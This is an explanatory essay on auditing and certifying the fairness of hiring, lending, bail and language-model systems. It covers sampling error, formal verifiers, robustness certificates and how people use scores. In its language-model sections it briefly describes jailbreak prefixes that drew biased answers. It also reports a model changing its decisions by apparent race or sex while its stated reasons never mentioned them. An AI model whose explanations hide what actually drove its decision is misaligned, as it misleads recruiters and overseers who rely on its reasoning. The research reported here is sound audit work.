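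A regulator who wants to penalize a company must instead prove that the gap exceeds the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates this task from screening for possible problems. A regulator announcing violations should keep false accusations rare. In screening, a missed problem may do more harm than an extra warning, so the paper offers a more sensitive test that raises more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance. Failure to find a violation doesn't show that a company's system is fair.

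### Many subgroups at once

A tool can treat women and ethnic minorities acceptably on average and still treat minority women badly. Checking combinations of traits quickly multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from just six traits, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. The hiring tool's 2,000 test applicants could not include one person from each group.

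One proposal is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so that noisy results from small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness tests are supposed to protect. If the tolerance is 1 point, a model can never fail the test for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if it is wrong about every member.

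Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If an examiner tests 50 groups that the model treats fairly, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 92% when the tests are independent. Testing the same group every month has a similar effect. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) address this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new datasets from the original one with replacement. In each new dataset, they record the largest estimation error in any subgroup, after scaling for group size. They then set the margins wide enough to contain this largest error in, for example, 95% of cases. The resulting bounds hold for all the subgroups together.

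Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging problems than for certifying their absence, because a false flag leads only to a second look. They limit the expected share of flags that are false, for instance to 10%. In ProPublica's data on 6,781 defendants, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate under COMPAS was more than 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged younger black defendants, but also nearly every subgroup under 25, a pattern that the original comparison between black and white defendants couldn't have revealed.

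A certificate should list subgroups that are too small to test as unresolved. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of each gap that chance can't explain. A 15-point gap with a 12-point margin of error counts as 3, and with a 20-point margin it counts as zero. This makes sense during training, because it stops developers from "correcting" noise. On a certificate it could mislead, because a group of five people will nearly always score zero, and many such groups lower the average score.

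### When the records are wrong

More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the records put people in the wrong group or give them the wrong outcome.

Many companies don't record their customers' or applicants' ethnicity, so examiners infer it from names and addresses. Suppose 30% of the people with a certain surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. One of them lives in a neighborhood that is home to 0.4% of group B's members and 0.1% of group A's. The weights are 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for group B and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for group A, so the probability that this person belongs to group B is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.07), or 63%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each group. An examiner who classifies this person as a member of group B has a 37% chance of being wrong.

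Random mistakes in assigning applicants to groups make gaps look smaller. If the examiner puts 20% of each group's 1,000 applicants into the other group, the hiring tool's selection rates appear to be 40.8% and 28.2% instead of 45% and 24%, and the apparent gap is 12.6 points instead of 21. At the same error rate, a true gap of 3 points would look like 1.8 and pass a 2-point tolerance, however many applicants the examiner tested.

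Other mistakes can make a gap look larger than it is. Suppose the examiner misfiles only the 200 members of group B who live in mostly A neighborhoods, and the tool selects 44% of them but 19% of the other 800. The apparent gap is then almost 26 points. A certificate that relies on inferred groups therefore needs an estimate of the error rate and of who gets misfiled, ideally from a sample of people who have stated their ethnicity.

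Using only the cases with recorded ethnicity is also risky, because those people may not be representative. Anterior's 920 cases were the 13% of the total in which the medical documents happened to mention race.

Biased outcomes are harder to spot. Suppose 200 applicants in group B are qualified, but managers have wrongly recorded 50 of them as unqualified. A tool that has learned to repeat the managers' mistakes passes 80% of the 150 people recorded as qualified and 10% of the other 50. It therefore passes 125 of the 200 qualified people, or 62.5%. But an examiner who uses the managers' records will find a true positive rate of 80%, the same as in group A.

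Roy and colleagues describe a similar problem with an American algorithm for finding patients with high health needs. It predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and gave black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The algorithm's overall performance figures did not reveal this. Anterior's test may have the same weakness, because it treats the nurses' decisions as correct. If the nurses were stricter with some patients, software that copied them would still look fair.

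Roy and colleagues conclude that an audit that finds no disparity has at least three possible explanations: there is none, the examiner looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. They deliberately broke an audit procedure on synthetic data, so they can't say how often each explanation applies in real hospitals. An examiner who reports the sample sizes, intervals and sources of the labels at least lets readers consider the alternatives.

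### Training data and new data

Developers can train a model with a penalty for treating groups unequally, which pushes the gap between groups in the training data towards zero. But the model may achieve this by adapting to accidental features of the people in that data, in which case the gap reappears with new people. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found this effect in neural networks trained on the COMPAS data, and it was largest when there was little training data. With some methods meant to make models fairer, the difference between the training gap and the gap on new data was twice as large as with ordinary training.

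Unequal group sizes contribute to the problem. Laakom and colleagues derived a limit on the effect that depends on 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For a fixed total number of people, this sum is smallest when the groups are the same size. They then filled each training batch with equal numbers of men and women. One method's gap on new data fell from 2.6 points to 0.3 with 2,500 training examples, but only from 5.6 to 4.2 with 250.

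An examiner should therefore ignore fairness figures measured on the training data and test the model on cases the developer has never seen. If the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes on the examiner's cases, those cases effectively become training data, and the examiner needs new ones.

### Changing only the name

Correspondence tests avoid several of these problems. Researchers originally used them on human employers, sending out pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name and counting the replies. Testers choose names that suggest a particular group, so they don't have to infer anyone's ethnicity. They also don't need to know who is qualified, because the two applications are otherwise identical.

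The method suits language models, which process names along with the rest of an application and can handle thousands of applications cheaply. Suppose an examiner gives a model 1,000 applications twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. Forty pass only with the A name and twenty only with the B name. The gap in pass rates is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.5. Pairing narrows the interval by removing the differences between applicants. If the examiner had compared two separate sets of 1,000 applicants with selection rates around 30%, the margin of error would have been about 4 points, too large to distinguish a 2-point gap from zero.

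The examiner should use many names for each group, since a single name may also suggest age or social class. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each application needs several runs. The examiner should use the employer's actual prompt, because small changes in the instructions can also alter the results. Submitting the two versions separately keeps the model from comparing them.

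A correspondence test can show that a name changes the decision, which is strong evidence of unequal treatment. Finding no difference is much less informative. If the hiring tool never reads the name, both versions of an application always get the same score, yet the tool still selects group B at 53% of group A's rate. Career breaks, schools, addresses and writing style can all be related to group membership, and a test that changes only the name does not measure their effect. Changing more of them at once makes the two applicants less comparable, so it becomes debatable whether the model should have treated them alike.

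### What the auditor is allowed to see

The available tests depend on what the owner of the system lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | How results change with inputs the auditor chooses | Selection and error rates for real applicants |
| The owner's records | Selection and error rates by group in past cases | How the model treats cases missing from the records |
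| The model itself | Results for any input, and whether a fairer version is possible | Rates for real applicants, unless the auditor also has records |

Outputs alone can be enough to find a serious disparity. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* uses prices that ProPublica collected from 34 insurers in Illinois for one invented customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only the address changed, across 923 zip codes. After adjustment for a zip code's average claims and whether it was in Chicago, every insurer charged between $34 and $158 a year more where at least half the residents were not white. The industry had objected that average claims are a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk, and an auditor can't settle that without the insurers' records. The comparison is also between neighborhoods, so it can't show what individual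 minority customers pay.

Records fill part of this gap. Cherian and Candès's method requires only the model's predictions for cases it wasn't trained on, and the outcomes and group memberships for those cases. The owner doesn't have to reveal how the model works. But the owner usually supplies the records, so the auditor should choose the period they cover and the sampling rule, and check the number of cases against another source.

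An auditor with access to the model can investigate whether the disparity was avoidable. *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, by Black and Stoyanovich, reprints a 2023 paper describing how outside investigators did this for the online lender Upstart. The investigators built alternative models from different subsets of the input variables and compared their racial disparities and predictive performance. They could not have learned from Upstart's outputs or past decisions what a different model would have done.

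## Proving that a model meets a fairness criterion

An auditor with access to a model can sometimes prove that it meets a fairness criterion, instead of estimating from a sample whether it does. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is at least three times the repayments. The rule doesn't use the applicant's sex, so changing the sex on an application never changes the decision, even for applicants nobody has tested.

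Most models are too complicated to check by reading them, so examiners use software called a verifier. They give it the model, a criterion in mathematical form and a description of the people the claim covers. That description can be a simulated population, all possible pairs of similar people, or all populations close to the test data. If the description is wrong, even a correct proof may be useless for judging how the model treats real applicants.

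### Proofs about a simulated population

Selection rates depend on who applies, so a proof about those rates needs a population model, which is a program that generates invented people whose traits occur at realistic frequencies. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the example of an employer who offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years' experience. In the population model, college rank follows a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10 for both sexes. Experience averages 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5.

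Under these assumptions, 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women get an offer. The ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. But if women average 8 years' experience instead of 10, 73% of them get an offer and the ratio falls to 0.75, so the same hiring rule fails.

FairSquare, the first verifier of this kind, dates from 2017. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) explains how it calculates such rates for more complicated rules. FairSquare treats each person as a point in space, with one dimension for each feature. The people from one group whom the employer hires fill a region of this space, which is often irregular. FairSquare packs the region with boxes that don't overlap and adds up the probability that a person falls inside one of them, which gives a lower limit on the true probability. Doing the same for everyone outside the region gives an upper limit.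 As FairSquare adds boxes, the limits move closer together, until they establish whether the ratio between the groups is above or below the threshold.

Albarghouthi and colleagues tested their verification tool, FairSquare, on 13 small programs that predicted whether someone had a high income, pairing each with three population models. A program counted as fair if women's rate of favorable predictions exceeded 85% of men's. FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 combinations fair and 11 unfair, and ran out of time on the other seven. The largest neural networks tested had only two hidden units, whereas modern ones can have millions.

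The result often depended on the population model. One decision tree was fair if people's features were unrelated, but unfair under both population models that included correlations. None of the trees used the person's sex.

Bastani and colleagues made verification much faster with VeriFair, which draws random people from the population model and runs the classifier on them. An ordinary margin of error, such as one from Hoeffding's inequality, is valid only if the examiner fixes the sample size in advance. VeriFair uses a wider margin that stays valid however often it checks the results, so it can keep sampling until the margin no longer includes the threshold. The examiner chooses the permitted probability of a wrong verdict, which was one in ten billion in most experiments.

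VeriFair solved all 39 of FairSquare's problems in under 200 seconds each. Bastani and colleagues also tested VeriFair on a neural network that recognizes drawings of dogs, to see whether the network missed more of the dogs drawn outside the United States. A second network generated the drawings, and the two networks together had about 16 million parameters. VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and about ten minutes. But when the tolerance was almost exactly equal to the true disparity, VeriFair had not finished after 96 hours.

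Certifying the hiring tool to within 2 points took more than 34,000 real applicants from group B, while a population model can generate 34,000 simulated ones with some computing. But the one-in-ten-billion figure covers only the chance of error from random sampling. If the network that generates the drawings imitates foreign ones poorly, the verdict may be wrong no matter how many drawings VeriFair examines.

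*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a population model, perhaps based on census data, and require companies to verify their systems against it. This would stop companies from choosing a population that makes their systems look fair. But warehouse job applicants are not a random sample of the general population, so an employer's system might pass with the official model and fail with the employer's own applicants.

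Exact calculation can also help with small subgroups, which are hard to assess by sampling. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) considers models that are probability distributions, structured so that probabilities are easy to compute. The verifier searches for combinations of facts about a person where adding a protected trait would shift the prediction by more than a set tolerance. It skips groups of combinations when it can show that none of them could exceed the tolerance. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the model has none, even in subgroups too small to test with real people.

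### Certificates for pairs of similar people

Individual fairness doesn't require a model of the population, because it applies to every pair of similar people, however rare they are. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) restates the standard definition, in which two people's outputs can differ by at most L times the distance between the people. Suppose the hiring tool gives scores out of 100, a year of experience counts as a distance of one, and L is 4. Two applicants who differ only by a year of experience then get scores at most 4 points apart. They may still get different decisions if one scores 69 and the other 71, because the cutoff is 70.

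Many verifiers use a simpler version, in which two people count as similar only if they are identical apart from their protected traits, and both must get the same decision. The verifier searches for a counterexample among people whose attributes fall within realistic ranges, such as working 1 to 100 hours a week. It can find one, prove that there are none in those ranges, or stop without an answer.

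Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, describe an earlier study of 25 classifiers in which the verifier found counterexamples for 19, reached no conclusion on six and proved none fair. A single counterexample is enough to fail a classifier, even if it describes a person who has never existed, so the result doesn't measure how many real people the classifiers treated unfairly.

This kind of verification is also difficult for a mathematical reason. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a regulator who certifies a bank's lending system. The regulator lists sensitive variables, such as gender, and allowed variables, such as salary, which the bank may use even though they are related to the sensitive ones. The system is fair if changing the sensitive variables while holding the allowed ones fixed never changes a decision.

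Chockler and Halpern prove that deciding whether a system is fair in this sense is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Their proof uses a system that approves everyone in one group, and approves members of the other group only if a logical formula about their remaining features is true. This system is fair exactly when the formula is true for every combination of features, and checking that is a well-known co-NP-complete problem.

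Checking one applicant is much easier. If the sensitive variables are sex with two values, ethnicity with nine and religion with eight, the regulator can run the system on all 144 combinations. Chockler and Halpern consider certification manageable in practice because the regulator can check a large sample of real applicants this way and ignore combinations of characteristics that no applicant has. The result is then again a statistical claim rather than a proof. If 3,000 randomly chosen applicants all pass, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one applicant in a thousand would fail the check.

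The regulator also needs to know how the bank calculates its inputs. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, the bank converts salaries into its own units and changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. If the regulator allows salary as an input and doesn't notice the encoding, the bank can base its decisions entirely on gender.

Real features also constrain each other. For example, nobody aged 20 has 15 years' work experience. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) finds that checking whether a classifier ignores protected traits is still co-NP-complete when the verifier excludes such impossible combinations. For another criterion, which depends on the explanations for each decision, the paper shows only that the problem belongs to a complexity class that may be considerably harder.

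Zhang and Sun start with a fair model and keep it fair during training, instead of proving that the finished model is fair. A network with all its weights at zero gives everyone the same answer, so it is fair, but it is useless and can hardly learn. They therefore start with tiny random weights and use a verifier to confirm that the network is fair, which is easy because it doesn't need to be accurate yet. During training, they hide people's protected traits with randomized response, a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects in which chance decides whether a person gives the true answer. They prove that every training step then preserves fairness. In their experiments, the models were accurate, and training took much less computation than an alternative that runs a verifier throughout.

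The weakness of this approach is the criterion, because a model can meet it and still mark applicants down for career breaks that mostly women take. Tests that change only the applicant's name have the same weakness.

### Certificates for populations near the test data

A certificate for one set of applicants may not hold for next year's applicants. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) calculates the largest disparity that could occur in any population within a stated distance of the test data.

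They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one population into another. The simplest version averages the movement over everyone. The distance is 2 if every applicant's test score falls by 2 points, and also 2 if a tenth of the applicants lose 20 points and the others lose none. A stricter version uses the largest movement that any one person has to make, which gives distances of 2 and 20.

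With the stricter version, the worst case is easy to find. Suppose no applicant's features can move by more than δ, 3% of group A miss the cutoff by less than δ, and 4% of group B pass it by less than δ. In the worst case, all these people cross the cutoff, so the gap in selection rates grows by 7 points.

Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit:

worst gap ≤ measured gap + (share of people within δ of the cutoff) ÷ (share of people in the smaller group).

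"Group" here means the people whose rates the criterion compares. For the true positive rate, the smaller group is the qualified applicants from group B, who are 200 of the 2,000 applicants, or 10%. If 1% of all applicants are close to the cutoff, that is 20 people, and all of them might belong to this group. The measured gap of zero could then become 10 points. The guarantee loosens quickly as δ grows and brings more people within reach of the cutoff, especially when the smaller group is very small:

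| Applicants within δ of the cutoff | Points added if the smaller group is 50% of the total | If it is 10% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 2% | 4 | 20 | 100 |

A gap can't exceed 100 points, so the bottom right entry guarantees nothing.

Versions based on average movement let a few people move a long way if others stay put. In the worst case, the people who move are those who add the most to the gap for the distance they need to cross the cutoff. A small δ adds little to the gap if nobody is close to the cutoff, but if there are people right next to it, the added gap grows roughly as δ^(q/(q + 1)), where q determines how heavily the distance counts large movements. With q = 2, making δ eight times smaller only reduces the added gap to about a quarter. A provider therefore can't get a tight guarantee just by assuming a slightly smaller shift.

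The experiments used eight datasets and four families of classifiers. Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from a dataset and found that the measured disparity varied a lot, even when the model stayed the same. They then trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 home-equity credit applications, with δ at 0.01 and q at 2. The worst-case figure was usually above the disparity in the full dataset, as the theory predicts. This is encouraging, but the samples and the full dataset came from the same source, so the experiment tested protection against an unlucky sample more than against a real change in the applicants.

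The calculation also assumes that each group's size and share of qualified people stay exactly the same. Such a certificate doesn't cover a year in which more people from group B apply or more of them are qualified.

Taturyan and colleagues study changes in the groups' relative sizes. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population grows from 0% to 100%. The largest possible change, 40 points, equals the gap between the groups, so closing the gap also makes the overall rate independent of the groups' relative sizes. Taturyan and colleagues train models to keep the overall rate stable whatever those sizes are. Their guarantee needs no δ, but it assumes that the people within each group stay the same, whereas Ehyaei and colleagues allow them to change, so neither certificate fully covers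 an employer that expects both kinds of change.

### Proofs about a secret model

Companies often refuse to show their models to outsiders. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but if the company later switched to different weights, they wouldn't match the code. The company then proves that the model that matches the code passed a fairness check, and that the same model produced a particular customer's decision.

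FairProof, which Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues presented in 2024, gives each customer a certificate of individual fairness. The certificate states a distance, and for anyone within that distance of the customer, changing the protected traits doesn't change the decision. A cryptographic proof lets the customer check the certificate without seeing the model. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because the company has to translate the calculations into a cryptographic form, so the experiments used small networks.

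OATH, by Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), proves group fairness and handles networks with tens of millions of parameters. To save work, it proves only a random sample of the answers that customers received. Suppose a company secretly uses another model for 1% of its customers. If the auditor checks 300 random answers, the chance of catching at least one from the other model is 95%, whether the company has ten thousand customers or ten million. If the company does this to only one customer in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

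A cryptographic proof can show that the company ran the agreed test on the agreed model. But if the company also chose the test data, it may have chosen people for whom the model works well, and the proof would still be valid. The auditor should therefore choose the data.

### Algorithms that may return no model

Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, include the fairness check in the training procedure. The user sets a criterion, a tolerance and an acceptable probability of error. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising model and keeps the rest for a safety test. It returns the model only if the test shows, with the chosen confidence, that the disparity is within the tolerance. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

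Suppose selection rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points between two groups, and the measured gap is 1 point, with about 30% of each group selected. If the safety test has 500 people per group, the upper limit of the gap at 95% confidence is 5.8 points, so the algorithm returns no model. With 1,000 people per group, the limit is 4.4 points, so the algorithm returns the model.

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, so if the user asks for 95% confidence, the algorithm will release a model that violates the criterion at most 5% of the time. This assumes that the people in the safety test resemble those the model will later be used on, and that the developer doesn't rerun the algorithm on the same test data until something passes. The algorithm may also return no model, which may be hard for an employer with a launch date to accept.

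### Certificates for language models

Verifiers that analyze a network's weights cannot handle large language models. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lumos* that these methods become too imprecise on such large models, and that the companies behind the leading models keep the weights secret. A model that accepts any text will give a biased answer to some prompt, so a useful certificate has to bound how often this happens.

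*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called LLMCert-B. The examiner defines a large collection of prompt sets, each made up of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The tool picks sets at random, gives the prompts to the model and passes the answers to a bias detector, which checks whether they treat the groups differently. It then uses the number of sets without detected bias to calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the model's response to a random set from the collection is unbiased.

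If the model passes all 50 sets in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate runs from about 93% to 100%. Raising the lower limit to 99% takes about 370 sets with no failures. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model, so most of the work is generating and checking the answers.

The choice of prompts matters far more. Chaudhary and colleagues added different prefixes to ordinary prompts, including random strings and mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts that get around a model's safety training). The jailbreaks were especially effective at producing biased answers, and larger models were not consistently fairer. A certificate for polite questions doesn't cover such prompts. Even a certificate for jailbreaks covers only the average one in the collection, not the most effective one, which a determined user will look for.

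Small changes in wording can also alter a language model's answers, so *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline. If changing the demographic group alters 12% of a model's answers and harmless rewording alters 10%, most of the apparent bias may be general instability. The bias detector can also miss subtle stereotypes, in which case the interval will be narrow and too favorable.

### What a proof takes for granted

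Verification can't show whether the criterion is the right one. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a bank that lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. All men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and all women have low salaries and low impulsivity, so everybody gets a loan and the system is fair. If the regulator makes salary an allowed variable, the test has to hold it fixed while changing the applicant's gender. A woman with a low salary then becomes a man with a low salary and high impulsivity. The bank would refuse that man, so the system counts as unfair, although it still lends to everyone.

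Individual fairness also requires a decision about who is similar to whom. An examiner could compare a woman who spent six years at home with her children to a man with the same career gap, or to the man she might have been, who probably would have kept working. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) describes discrimination testing as imagining the same person in another life, and questions the habit of changing one trait while keeping everything else equal. A causal model can specify which other features would have changed too. But *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) treats such a model as a view that the people involved have agreed on, since there is no ground truth to check it against. If they disagree about why women have more career gaps, each side can have a proof that is valid under its own causal model.

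Wrong labels are also a problem. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, because their distance puts qualified and unqualified people infinitely far apart. If managers wrongly recorded a quarter of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified, as in the earlier example, a certificate based on those records would contain the same error for every population within the distance.

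The distance is also a guess about the future. An employer can measure how much its applicants changed between past years and allow for somewhat more. But if it opens a warehouse in another country, it won't know whether the new applicants are within that distance until they apply.

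## What deployment adds to a tested model

A correct proof about a model covers only the model. In use, the hiring tool is one step among several, and the other steps can make the outcome unfair even when the model behaves as certified.

### Fair steps in an unfair process

Suppose the employer uses two screens in a row, a scoring tool and then an automated video interview. The tool passes 60% of group A and 51% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.85. The interview passes 50% of the remaining candidates in group A and 42.5% of those in group B, again a ratio of 0.85. Overall, 30% of group A and 21.7% of group B get through, a ratio of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, so the process fails the four-fifths rule even though each screen meets it. If two companies supplied the screens, each could hold an accurate certificate for its own screen. A third screen of the same kind would lower the ratio to 0.61, while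 one that favored group B could partly offset the first two.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that the problem also affects individual fairness. Its main example is online advertising, where a job advertiser and a seller of household goods compete for one space on a person's screen. Suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them half the time. The seller bids for the first person 60% of the time and for the second 20% of the time, because the first is a likelier customer, and the seller wins whenever both bid. The first person then sees the job advertisement 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5) and the second 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), although each advertiser behaved fairly by the standards of its own task.

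The general theorem is that, apart from trivial cases, for any two tasks there are classifiers that treat similar people similarly on their own but stop doing so when they compete, whatever rule decides between them.

A different theorem covers people who need only one success out of several attempts, such as students applying to college. Suppose fairness requires two students' chances to differ by at most 10 percentage points, and every college admits one with 10% probability and the other with 20%. If both apply to the same two colleges, their chances of at least one place are 19% and 36%, a gap of 17 points. With chances of 60% and 70% at each college, the gap shrinks to 7 points. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding a fair college to a fair system keeps the system fair if everyone has at least an even chance of a place both in the existing system and at the new college.

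These theorems prove that bad combinations exist, not that they are common. But Dwork and Ilvento point to field studies in which job advertisements meant for both sexes reached men and women unevenly, because other advertisers were competing hard for some people's attention. The obvious correction can still leave some women out. A job advertiser that sees it is reaching too few women may bid more for women in general. If sellers of baby products still outbid it for mothers, its extra advertisements go to women without children. The figures for men and women then match, but mothers still don't see the job. The advertiser can't check for this if it isn't allowed to record who has children.

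Some combinations have a simple remedy. The advertising platform can choose at random which advertiser gets to consider a person, then run only that advertiser's classifier. This preserves fairness, although fewer people see any advertisement. An employer that interviews people in order of application until it fills the post favors those who heard about it early from friends at the company. It can avoid this by interviewing applicants in random order. Someone has to examine the whole process to notice that either remedy is needed.

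### What people do with the scores

The hiring tool passes 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. Suppose recruiters then interview 95% of the group A applicants who pass but only 80% of those from group B, whether or not they are qualified. Then 76% of group A's qualified applicants get an interview, compared with 64% of group B's. This 12-point gap would not appear in a test of the model.

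Selbst and colleagues warned that judges could undo a guarantee in this way. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) measured what happened in Kentucky when judges who already had a computed risk score for each defendant also started to receive recommendations. From June 2011, if the score was low or moderate, the system recommended not setting money bail, the sum a defendant must post to leave jail. High-risk cases came with no recommendation, so Albright used them to estimate how bail decisions would have changed without the recommendations.

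In 142,089 cases, the recommendation increased the share of defendants without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the reform, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it, and the difference also appeared between people with identical scores.

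Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, who work in different counties, rather than from individual judges following the advice for white defendants and ignoring it for black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own general response to the reform, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Where the share of black defendants was 10 points higher, judges responded to the recommendation 4.1 points less. So an examiner who checked each judge separately for unequal treatment would have missed most of the disparity.

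Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that this protection may be weaker in racially mixed counties. The data can't confirm this, partly because the pattern is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for whether a county is rural. The reform also required judges to consider the risk scores, which some had previously ignored. Albright (2025), a revised version with the same title, estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. It attributes most of the overall increase in leniency to the recommendations, and focuses on that average effect rather than the racial comparison.

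Overriding a score isn't always a fault. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia's courts, which introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Fewer than half of the defendants recommended for alternatives to prison received them. Young defendants had high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges traditionally consider youth a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the probability of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4 points.

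Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' relative sentence lengths. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores there, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An examiner therefore needs records of both the score and the final decision for each group, and should ask for the reasons behind overrides before treating them as a safeguard or a bias.

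### The same tool somewhere else

All of Kentucky's counties received recommendations calculated in the same way, but the effects differed. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to expect such differences the portability trap. Programmers learn to write code that works anywhere, and the same method for sorting cases into two classes can predict loan defaults, crimes or bad hires. Selbst and colleagues argue that designing for fairness requires assumptions about a particular setting, so a system that suits one court may not suit the next.

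Suppose the hiring tool gives points for a forklift license, and qualified people in both groups usually have one. The employer then opens a warehouse in a city where many members of group B hold a foreign license that the tool doesn't recognize. Many qualified people from group B now don't get those points, so the equal true positive rates on the certificate no longer hold.

A new test would catch this, and developers have methods for adapting a model to new data. Selbst and colleagues object that these methods represent a new setting only as a change in the statistics. In the new city, a different group may be disadvantaged, or rejected applicants may have no other large employer to turn to. Either could be a reason to choose another fairness criterion, but adjusting the model would not reveal that. An issuer can reuse its procedure, but it has to reconsider which groups and harms matter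 in the new city.

### When the prompt changes

An employer can change the setting in which a language model works by adding a paragraph to the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whom to interview based on real résumés from information technology workers. They varied the names to suggest black or white and male or female applicants, and always included one of four instructions against discrimination.

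With simple prompts, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in four models with openly available weights. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in one of these models, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across the experiments was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions.

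Every clear gap favored black over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same size after they removed it.

The details interacted in ways that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning would not have helped a recruiter find the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written explanations gave only ordinary professional reasons and never mentioned race or sex.

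Deleting the names isn't enough either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favored graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically black institutions, over those of Georgetown and Emory. College names also suggest other things, such as prestige, so this test alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

One response to these problems is to change the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction associated with race or sex. If texts about men average 3 along the sex direction and texts about women average 1, the method sets the value to the midpoint, 2, for every applicant. It repeats this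 for every word and in every layer of the model.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all the settings they tried, and usually below 1. It also worked for the college résumés, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented examples. That makes it more likely that race caused the preference. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the drop was small for most models.

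An employer can only do this with access to the model's internals, so an employer using a closed commercial model depends on the provider. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and generally left out detailed job descriptions, so a real prompt could produce gaps that they didn't test for. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study and may behave differently. Still, a certificate for a hiring system built on a language model should identify the whole prompt, and the examiner should run the test again when the employer rewrites it.

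### A job agency from end to end

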